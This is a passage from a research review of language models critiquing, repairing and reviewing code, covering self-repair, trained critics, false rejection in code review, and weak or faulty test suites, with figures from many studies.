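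Arimbur also asked four models to explain a bug in one or two sentences before fixing it. Over two rounds of repair, Llama 3.3 70B's score rose by 6.7 points with a minimal repair prompt, 11.0 points when it explained the bug first, and 12.2 points when it wrote a longer step-by-step analysis. The corresponding gains for Llama 3.1 8B were 9.8, 10.4 and 11.6 points. This suggests that stronger models make better use of their own explanations. But the evidence is noisy, because the 70B model's first attempts scored between 81.1% and 84.1% in the three runs with the same prompt.

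The point at which written critique stops helping has therefore shifted as models have become stronger. Resampling beats self-repair for very small models, while repair works at least about as well for larger ones and often takes less compute. Neither Verma nor Arimbur tested a leading model from late 2026, and such a model would have few failures to repair on HumanEval.

### A critic who knows more

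Olausson and colleagues suspected that a model's own feedback was limiting its repairs, so they had a different model write the feedback. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote it for Code Llama, or GPT-4 wrote it for GPT-3.5, repair beat both self-repair and resampling at every budget. The model making the repairs was the same, so the improvement over self-repair came from the feedback.

They then asked 16 programmers to criticise 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, with two people on each. For each program, GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each human comment and 25 from each of two comments of its own.

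| Difficulty | Successful repairs with GPT-4's feedback | Successful repairs with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Overall | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Overall, human feedback increased the number of successful repairs by a factor of 1.58. The relative advantage grew with difficulty and reached fourfold on competition problems. Of 80 comments each, 32 of GPT-4's were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers'. The programmers also suggested large changes slightly more often, and seven of their comments expressed uncertainty, while none of GPT-4's did.

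Only two of the programmers' 80 comments included pseudocode or a block of Python, though many contained a short expression. Ordinary language could therefore convey corrections that GPT-4 had failed to find. But almost half of the repairs based on human feedback failed. Wrong comments could explain some of those failures, and GPT-4's limits as a repairer could explain others. The study did not measure how long people spent on each program, so it does not show whether their help was worth the time.

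This experiment used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so the size of its disadvantage is weak evidence about today's models. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives a more recent comparison, though for flawed responses in general rather than code repair. On naturalistic examples, a large model resolved 70% of the problems without external feedback and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. The large model noticed more problems on its own and gained less from feedback, but the feedback still supplied something it had missed.

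Users know some things that a model cannot find out by studying the program. Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, shortened detailed programming tasks to one-sentence summaries that left out important requirements. Ten models then wrote programs and revised them up to five times. In some conditions the models criticised their own work. In others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the user. It had the full task and a correct solution, but was told not to give the solution away. The table shows the average share of test cases passed on three benchmarks.

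| Task description and feedback | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description, no feedback | 33.5% | 69.9% | 71.4% |
| Summary, self-critique | 3.4% | 27.4% | 48.3% |
| Summary, one sentence from the user | 27.1% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Summary, a paragraph from the user | 38.1% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Summary, suggested code from the user | 42.8% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

A paragraph of written feedback recovered nearly all the performance lost by shortening the task description, and on APPS the models did better with it than with the full description. Suggested code worked better than a paragraph on two benchmarks and worse on the third. Both kinds of feedback revealed more than an ordinary user might, because the simulated user could see a solution. Models critiquing their own code could not see one, which is the situation Li and Shi's information argument describes.

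One of the shortened tasks asked how long a passenger would wait for lunch on a plane, but didn't give the order in which the attendants served the seats. The simulated user could state that order in a sentence. A stronger critic might guess the order or ask for it, but could not deduce it.

### Training a critic with test results

If the critic is the weak point, developers can train it. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, as a critic in two stages. In the first stage, they had the model write critiques with access to test results, then trained it to write similar critiques without those results. In the second, they trained it on programming problems with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely.

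The reward depended on whether a critique led to a working repair. For each program, the critic wrote a group of different critiques, and a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote a revision from each. The revision earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training then made a critique more or less likely according to

A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the reward for its revision, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If only one critique in eight leads to a correct program, that critique receives a strong push upwards. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from.

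The trained critic received no test results during use. The table shows its effect on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. "Repaired" and "broken" are shares of all problems.

| Feedback for one revision | Correct at the end | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88% | – | – |
| Self-critique | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
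| Self-critique with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Trained critic, without test results | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

Self-critique repaired nearly as many programs as raw test results did, but it also broke more correct ones, so a critic can give useful advice and still bring little overall benefit. The trained critic repaired twice as many programs as self-critique and broke fewer than half as many. It reached the same final score as an untrained critic that had access to the test results.

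Xie and colleagues model repeated revision with two probabilities, which also show where it should level off. Let h be the chance that a round repairs a wrong program and d the chance that it breaks a correct one. If a share p of the programs is correct, the share after another round is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)h

The score stops changing when each round of critique breaks as many correct programs as it repairs wrong ones. This happens at p = h/(h + d), where p is the share of programs that are correct, h is the share of wrong programs repaired in a round, and d is the share of correct programs broken. For self-critique, the first-round figures are h = 2.5% and d = 23.1%, so the score should level off near 9.8%. After five rounds, it was 9.21%. For the trained critic, the same calculation gives 32%, but the score after five rounds was only 16.24%. The formula assumes that all wrong programs are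 equally easy to repair, but the easiest ones are probably repaired first.

After five rounds of its own criticism on CodeContests, GPT-4o had repaired 3.39% of the programs and broken 3.39%, so its score stayed at 20.61%. With the trained critic, it reached 25.45%, even though that critic came from a weaker model. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did slightly better with its own critiques than with the trained critic's, and on MBPP with extra tests, the trained critic added less than half a point.

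Extra attempts alone cannot explain the gain when no tests are available at the time of use. But a developer could instead have a model choose among several newly generated programs, and the main results do not compare critique with that approach using the same amount of compute.

Trained critics can also help agents that run code. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steer, Don't Solve* on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Every five or ten steps, a critic read the agent's work and gave general advice, for example that the agent was repeating a failed command or relying on an unsupported assumption. The critic did not write code or commands. The researchers trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters on critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, then trained the smaller one further to favour correct and clear advice.

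The trained critics raised the share of issues resolved by 5.6 to 16.0 points for six larger agents. An untrained 4B critic raised Qwen3-32B's score only from 8.8% to 10.2%, so a second opinion alone helped little. Claude Opus 4.6 as critic raised it to 26.8%, but the cost per issue rose from $0.05 to $0.28. The higher amount would pay for more than five separate attempts by the original agent, but Gandhi and colleagues do not use that as their baseline. For the agent GPT-OSS-20B, a trained critic lowered the cost from $0.07 to $0.03 because the agent finished in fewer steps.

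In their study of 132 critiques, 29% of those the small critics wrote after the first stage of training were both correct and specific, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Another 53% pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps. Most of the gap was in deciding and explaining what to do next, since the small critics were better at classifying the agent's errors than at this.

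Training a model to judge programs can also help it write them. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixed critique exercises into ordinary reinforcement learning and raised a 4B model's LiveCodeBench score to 59.0%, 2.4 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. But training only on critique did worse than training only on programming.

### Correct advice that the repairer does not use

Even an excellent critic cannot ensure that the repairer follows its advice. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics, science and general knowledge questions instead of code. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama models had up to ten attempts to use that feedback.

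All the models stopped short of the accuracy they would have reached by making full use of the feedback. On questions from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, even the best remained 15 to 25 points below that level. Jiang and colleagues examined the remaining errors and found that most came from models failing to follow clear and accurate feedback, while a smaller share came from poor feedback.

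Different models also failed on different questions. If English could not convey the necessary correction, we would expect them all to fail on the same ones. This is only indirect evidence, because each model made its own mistakes and received its own feedback. Jiang and colleagues ruled out overconfidence and familiarity with the subject as explanations, but did not find the cause.

The models improved much more with detailed feedback than when told only that the answer was wrong. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's final score on AIME was 26.7 points higher with detailed feedback. After feedback, Claude 3.7 reached nearly perfect accuracy on ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model exceeded 20% when the task used unfamiliar arithmetic rules. So the difficulty depends on what the model making the repair can already do. Models have improved greatly since these experiments, and these failure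 rates should not be taken as current.

### Learning from critiques without needing them later

Reinforcement learning normally gives a model a single score for each attempt. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds written critiques during training. The aim, as in Chen and Scheurer's method, is to improve the model's first answer when no critic is present. The experiments cover logic puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, but not code.

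In Song and colleagues' first method, self-distillation, the model answers a question, reads a critique and writes a second answer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce good second answers when it sees only the original question. Each second answer's reward is its score minus the average score of the first answers. If 30% of the first answers and all of the second answers are correct, each second answer receives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Comparing second answers only with one another would give 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing when every second answer was correct.

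The second method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict what the critic will write, alongside the usual training for correct answers. The model then has something detailed to learn from even when every attempt fails. Both methods trained Llama 3.1 8B, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. The table shows the accuracy of first answers.

| Task | Before training | Scores only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
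|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains were large on puzzles and small in mathematics, where the training and test questions differed more. Some of the improvement may come from knowledge passed on by a much larger critic. But the content of its critiques mattered, because self-distillation was less effective when they were replaced with a sentence that gave only the verdict.

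Including critiques in training was not enough on its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two turns improved the models' second answers but usually did little for their first. Training only on correct second answers, much as Chen and Scheurer's method keeps only repairs that pass unit tests, also did worse than self-distillation, which learns from failed revisions too. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to feedback that includes runtime errors. Song and colleagues still needed correct answers to score each attempt at the puzzles and mathematics, just as Chen and Scheurer's method needed unit tests.

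## How good is code review without running the code in 2026?

Language models that only read code now find nearly all the bugs that researchers plant in short programs with written requirements. They reject correct code more often than they miss bugs. They do worse on real changes to large projects, where the best systems find between a third and nearly three quarters of the known bugs, depending on the model and how much of the project it is given.

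### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a written requirement and a program and asked whether the program met the requirement. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1, all older than the current generation. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a set of 40 algorithms with known bugs. Each task had one program labelled correct and one labelled buggy.

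Jin and Chen compared three prompts for judging whether a program is correct. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second added a request for an explanation, and the third added a request for a corrected program if the answer was no. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs with the first prompt, 58.5% with the second and 73.2% with the third. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero across the three prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate rose less, from 26.2% to 36.0%.

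The models' reasons for rejecting correct programs were mostly claims about how the programs behaved. Of 4,190 explanations, 48% were claims of a logic error, often without an input that would expose it. Another 14% were based on a requirement that was not in the task, 13% were claims of a boundary mistake, such as using < instead of ≤, and 12% were based on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

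### The same test with newer models

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (November 2026), Farrag repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models from six companies. With the original labels and averaging method, these models rejected an average of 14.9% of the programs labelled correct when they gave only a verdict, and 20.3% when they also had to give an explanation and a fix. Jin and Chen's models averaged 41.9% and 60.7%.

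The longer prompt raised false rejection by a similar proportion in both studies, though the second study started from a much lower rate. Better models probably explain much of that difference, but Farrag also changed the sampling settings and the system prompt, so the comparison cannot show how much.

### Tests that never ran

Farrag then checked the labels and found that the MBPP tests in the original study had never run. For the three-lowest-numbers task, a test with the same mistake would look like this:

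```
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([-1, 0, 5, 6, 7]) == 18
```

This code defines a function called `check` but never calls it, so any program that loads without an error passes, including the faulty one that returns 4. All 533 MBPP programs labelled correct had passed this way, and so had 252 programs labelled buggy. When Farrag called the tests, 507 of the 533 passed and none of the 252 did.

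The MBPP collection's 533 pairs also covered only 91 different tasks, so one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times. More than half of the distinct buggy programs did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompts told the models to ignore. 28 of them differed only in indentation from a program that seemed correct. A model that followed the instructions and accepted one of these was marked wrong.

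To build a cleaner set, Farrag ran every program on the strongest public tests for its task, removed those whose labels the tests did not confirm, and added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. The resulting set has 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy.

### "Correct" programs with real bugs

Even after this audit, 79 of the 424 "correct" programs turned out to fail on valid inputs. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the supposedly correct program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The task's own example is also wrong, because it gives 4 as the answer for 5, and 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5.

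Farrag examined every "correct" program that at least one model had rejected when asked to explain and fix, and confirmed defects in 39 that earlier checks had missed. In 29 of these, a model's review had identified the defect. Many were Java translations in which a number grew too large for its type or a negative remainder behaved differently from Python's.

The table shows how much the measured rate of false rejection depends on the models and the labels. The first two rows cover only Python, and the last two include Java.

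| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Five older models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, labels checked against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The audited rates are too high, because they count many justified rejections as mistakes. The rates in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, and some that every model accepted may still be mislabeled. They also depend on how strict a reviewer should be. In 29 of the programs, the only defect appears at a numeric limit. If these programs count as correct, the rates become 5.0% and 8.7%.

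The models differed widely. The next table uses the audited labels, which understate the performance of models that noticed more of the real defects.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 13.9% | 14.6% |
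| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Farrag also tested stronger models from two of these families with the longest prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs, and Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%. Asking for an explanation and a fix affected both models less than it affected the smaller models in their families.

### Which bugs the models missed

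The six models had no test results and could not run anything, yet they accepted only 1.0% of the buggy programs with the shortest prompt and 0.8% with the longest. This is the best evidence in favour of reviewing code by reading it, but it covers only bugs planted for a benchmark.

Farrag's counts imply that, with the longest prompt, the six models rejected the 79 defective "correct" programs in about 285 of 474 reviews, or 60%. The true detection rate is probably lower, because many of these defects were discovered only after a model had rejected the program. Some of the defects are marginal, such as failures at numeric limits, but the models were still much better at finding planted bugs than faults that had survived years of use in a public benchmark.

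### What the explanations and fixes were worth

The buggy QuixBugs function for the greatest common divisor calls itself with the arguments in the wrong order:

```
return gcd(a % b, b)
```

Here `a % b` is the remainder when `a` is divided by `b`. In a short critique based only on reading the code, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave `gcd(35, 21)` as a counterexample and traced it. That call leads to `gcd(14, 21)`, which calls `gcd(14, 21)` again, so the function never finishes. The model proposed making the remainder the second argument, and the corrected function returned 7 and passed the tests.

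Such reviews were typical when the models correctly rejected code with a planted bug. According to a model acting as judge, 99.5% of 3,643 explanations identified the planted change. The judge could see both versions of the program, and it caught all 30 control explanations that blamed the wrong line. No human checked its judgements on the real reviews. Jin and Chen had reported that explanations matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, but a critic can point to the right line and still put the bug in a different category from the one used in the benchmark.

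The proposed fixes passed the task's tests in 93.1% of these reviews. The figure was 85.1% on the two strongest test suites, so weak tests account for some of the apparent success. So current models could usually find a planted bug in a short program, explain it and turn the explanation into working code.

Proposed edits were riskier when the program needed no fix. Of the edits proposed for programs that still counted as correct after the final check, 28.9% failed the tests or did not run.

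False rejections also matter more when bugs are rare. Suppose 10 of every 100 submitted programs are buggy. At the rates in the last row of the first table, a reviewer asked to explain and fix would reject 9.9 of the buggy programs and 5.3 of the correct ones, so about a third of its rejections would be wrong. A reviewer asked only for a verdict would reject just as many buggy programs and 3.3 correct ones. Asking for an explanation and a fix therefore adds two false rejections, but it also gives the developer 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. Farrag did not measure how much time those fixes would save.

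### Why the results of the examples changed so little

In another condition, Farrag ran the examples printed in each requirement and showed the models the results. This reduced false rejection by only 1.5 percentage points on the audited labels. On the labels checked against the requirements, the reduction was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

The most likely reason is that the models already had nearly all the information the results could provide. Each prompt contained the program, the example inputs and the expected answers. As in Li and Shi's argument, running the program could only save the model a calculation, and these programs were short enough for it to do the calculation itself.

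Passing the examples also does not answer most objections, because a model that rejects a program usually claims that it fails on some other input or breaks a rule the examples do not cover. The faulty three-lowest-numbers program passes its printed example, so that result would wrongly reassure a reviewer. In the factorial task, the results would even have marked the wrong answer as a match. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

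Giving reviewers the results of tests they cannot otherwise see can change their verdicts. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had models review patches (sets of edits to existing code) that coding agents had written for real software issues. In one condition, the reviewers received the overall result of the official tests. According to Farrag, five of the six reviewers then rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. The same tests had determined which patches counted as correct, so those two may have just repeated the result.

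Permission to run code is not enough to make reviews accurate either. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the buggy ones but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones, versus an average of 8.8% for the six models without tools. The agent used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own version and ran only that. Those runs could show that its fix worked, but they did not test its complaint about the original program. Some of the rejections may have been justified, since this comparison used the audited labels.

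### Reviews of hardware designs

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) found the same imbalance in reviews of Verilog code, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules, one correct and one buggy, each 6 to 134 lines long. Most of the bugs are real mistakes that models made when trying to write the module. Twelve models reviewed one module at a time against its specification, without a simulator. The table shows seven of the models.

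| Model | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

All the models except Llama missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. Their false rejections came from misapplied Verilog rules, requirements that were not in the specification, and objections to newer but legal forms of the language. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority vote did not help, because the five answers agreed on more than 90% of the modules.

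Mahmud also had to correct the labels. Six modules labeled buggy behaved correctly and had failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of the bugs the models appeared to miss.

For 42 designs, Mahmud compared real bugs with artificial ones made by a single small change, such as swapping an operator. Across the twelve models, the real bug was missed in 28 of 504 cases and the artificial one in 9 of 504. This also suggests that the false acceptance rate for mistakes programmers and models actually make is higher than the 1% found on planted bugs.

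Accuracy also depended on whether the model gave its verdict or its reason first. By default, the models gave the verdict first. In one case, Gemma 4 31B approved a circuit and then explained that it computed the opposite of what the specification required. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by about 8 points on average in the three models that Mahmud studied in detail. Telling them to trace the circuit step by step did not help if the trace still came after the verdict. When GPT-4.1 traced the circuit before giving a verdict, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules.

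This may help explain why asking for explanations seemed harmful in Jin and Chen's study. Their longest prompt also asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to inform it, and the request for a fix may have biased the models toward finding fault. Nobody has yet tested putting the explanation before the verdict on Jin and Chen's programs.

### Judging patches in a large project

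Short programs and single modules come with everything the reviewer needs. In a large project, a line of code can depend on a definition in another file. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Two patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year:

```
format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
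```

In ordinary Python, the lines in both patches turn the year 476 into "76", and a model that reasoned freely declared the patches equivalent. But the Django file has its own `format` function, which expects a date and crashes when given a number. A model can discover this without running the code if it looks up the definition.

Ugare and Chandra gave models a template to fill in. The model had to state what each patch changed, trace each test through both versions, and give a counterexample if it predicted different results. It could search the project's files but not run the project's code. On 170 difficult pairs of patches, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model took almost three times as many steps.

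A second trial used 200 patches by a coding agent, half of them correct. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 86% of the patches correctly from a single prompt, 87% when it could explore the project freely and 93% with the template. Access to the files brought almost no benefit until the template required the model to show evidence for each claim. The remaining errors included cases where the model assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed from the name of a library function whose source it could not see, or noticed a difference between the patches and dismissed it.

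An accuracy of 93% is high for reading code without running it, and it could let developers train models or choose among patches without setting up every project to run. But it does not show how well a model would do in an ordinary review, because the model had a correct patch for comparison and could read the tests that would decide the answer. The template was less useful for finding bugs. On 90 bugs from real Java projects, Claude Opus 4.5 located all the faulty places within five guesses for 47.8% of the bugs with the template and 43.3% without it. The template did not improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's results.

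### Finding unknown bugs in real changes

Developers usually propose a change to a project as a pull request, which others review before it becomes part of the code. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 bugs that developers reported in open-source Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. The reviewer had to find each bug in its pull request without knowing it existed.

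A March 2026 study tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with a single review and with repeated self-criticism, in which the model looked for bugs it had missed. A language model judged which comments identified the known bug and which were otherwise useful.

| Model and method | Known bugs found | Useful comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one review | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2, with self-criticism | 32.8% | 66.1% |
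| GPT-5-mini, one review | 18.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, with self-criticism | 27.6% | 47.7% |

The models found more bugs when they criticised their own reviews, but more of their comments were wrong or irrelevant. But in November, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with three judges, and self-criticism improved both measures for every model. The best systems still found about a third of the known bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful, so a developer who judged it by its comments alone would overestimate how many bugs it catches.

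Except for the commercial product, the reviewers in both studies received only the description of the change and the changed lines, and could not open other files or run code. A third is therefore a low estimate of what careful reading can achieve, also because GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents a copy of the whole project, in which they could search files and run code. The 1,000 open-source tasks contained bugs that developers had found during review or after accepting the change. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of these bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

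The agents could run code, but they mostly read and searched it. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. This suggests that they found bugs mainly by reading, but a single run can settle a question raised over many turns of reading, and Yang and colleagues do not report how many bugs the agents would have found without running code. Encouraging the agents to explore more improved performance by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Using several agents together improved it less, at more than five times the cost.

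Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on a large company's internal projects. Those tasks contained far more bugs that a reader could not infer from the changed lines. The models also could not have seen the company's code in training, while having seen the public projects' code may have helped them there. Agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant code, and some trusted a misleading comment or description. The study counts the bugs that agents found but not their false alarms, so it cannot show whether the newer models are also less likely to reject good code.

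Other results suggest that false alarms remain common. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares review systems by the share of known issues they found and the share of their comments that matched a known issue. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max found 23% to 29% of the issues, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched. With Claude Opus 4.8, it found 13%, and 16% of its comments matched. Codex found only 5%, but 28% of its comments matched. An unmatched comment can still be right, so the share of unmatched comments overstates the rate of false alarms.

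### What changed when OpenAI's reviewer could run code

OpenAI has trained a code reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that GPT-5 found more critical problems (higher recall) and raised fewer false alarms (higher precision) when it could search the whole project and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Training the model for review improved the results further. But GPT-5 was given the repository and the ability to run code together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The Django example suggests that access to the repository alone could prevent some mistakes.

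OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_check − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where P is a probability and each C is a cost. Suppose that a real bug would cost the developer 60 minutes later, that checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 22% chance of being right. If the problem would cost only 3 minutes, the comment is not worth making even when it is certainly right.

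Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. A change shows that the author thought the comment worth acting on, which is weaker evidence than a failing test.

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation GPT-5.1-Codex could use for each review and measured how many previously confirmed issues it found. It found many of the serious ones with only a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. But it consistently found a larger share of the issues in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and reducing its computation lowered the share more for Codex's code.

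## What do tests miss, and what can words supply?

A test suite can pass a wrong program because it tries too few inputs, or fail a correct one because an expected answer is wrong. Its results may also change between runs. Even a reliable suite checks only what a program does, so it reveals little about whether other people can read and maintain the code. Written feedback can supply some of what tests miss by explaining why a program fails, which general rule it breaks, what its users wanted and which problem matters most.

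### Too few inputs

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, wrote many more tests for HumanEval to see how many wrong programs the original ones had accepted. One problem asks for the elements that two lists share, in ascending order and without repeats. ChatGPT's solution, slightly simplified, was wrong:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
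    return list(set(shared))
```

The function finds the shared elements and sorts them, but then converts the sorted list to a set and back, and a Python set does not keep its elements in order. Small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in ascending order, so the function passes all of HumanEval's tests. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

To find such inputs automatically, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per problem. A program then made small random changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For 83 of the problems, the researchers wrote conditions that every input had to meet, so that no program would fail on an input the task did not allow. A reference solution supplied the expected outputs.

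This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its programs that HumanEval had accepted was wrong. Two open models that had done no better than ChatGPT on the original tests outperformed it on the larger set.

Most of the new tests were unnecessary. With an average of 16 selected tests per problem, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its score on the full set. But Liu and colleagues chose these tests partly by checking which ones caught wrong programs written by other models, and a developer testing a new function has no such collection.

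### Wrong expected answers and unreliable results

The new inputs also exposed defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, or 11% of the problems. One of these solutions checks whether a date is valid. With `m` for the month, `d` for the day and names in place of the lists of months, its main conditions are:

```
if m in months_with_31_days and d < 1 or d > 31:
    return False
if m in months_with_30_days and d < 1 or d > 30:
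    return False
```

The second condition should reject day 31 only in the four months that have 30 days. But Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition rejects day 31 in every month. If the tests took their expected answers from this solution, a correct program would fail them, and a repairer could make it pass only by adding the same bug.

Other tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same program. Tests of the faulty list function on lists of words would be flaky, because Python can change the order of words in a set between runs. A repairer might then stop after a lucky pass or attribute an older fault to its latest edit.

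The software that runs the tests can also make mistakes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes early repair experiments on the PHP interpreter in which the patched interpreter was used to help determine whether its own tests passed. It also reports that fixing the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs changed the verdicts on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified.

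### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

SWE-bench accepts a patch if it passes tests taken from the project, including those the developers wrote for their own fix. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. But the developers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, not to separate right from wrong in every fix a model might write.

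*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django in which a patch had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the developers' fix converts the password to a string first. The project's test used only the password "secret", which is already a string, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, although they would fail if the password were a number.

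A patch can also fix one function and break another that depends on it. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a different Django task in which the tests checked the output of `escape()` but never called `urlize()`, a function that processes web addresses and needed a matching change. A patch without that change passed every test.

Several studies have run further checks on patches that had already passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' available tests and then looked for inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. *UTBoost* (2025) used a model to write extra tests. Yu and colleagues also had a model write wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them.

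| Study | Patches that had passed | Further check | Patches that failed or differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | 877 | All the developers' tests | 68 (7.8%) failed |
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | 877 | Comparison with the developers' fix | 260 (29.6%) differed |
| *UTBoost* | 584, all for 26 tasks with weak tests | Extra tests | 92 (15.7%) failed |
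| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | Extra tests aimed at wrong patches | 2,184 (19.8%) failed |

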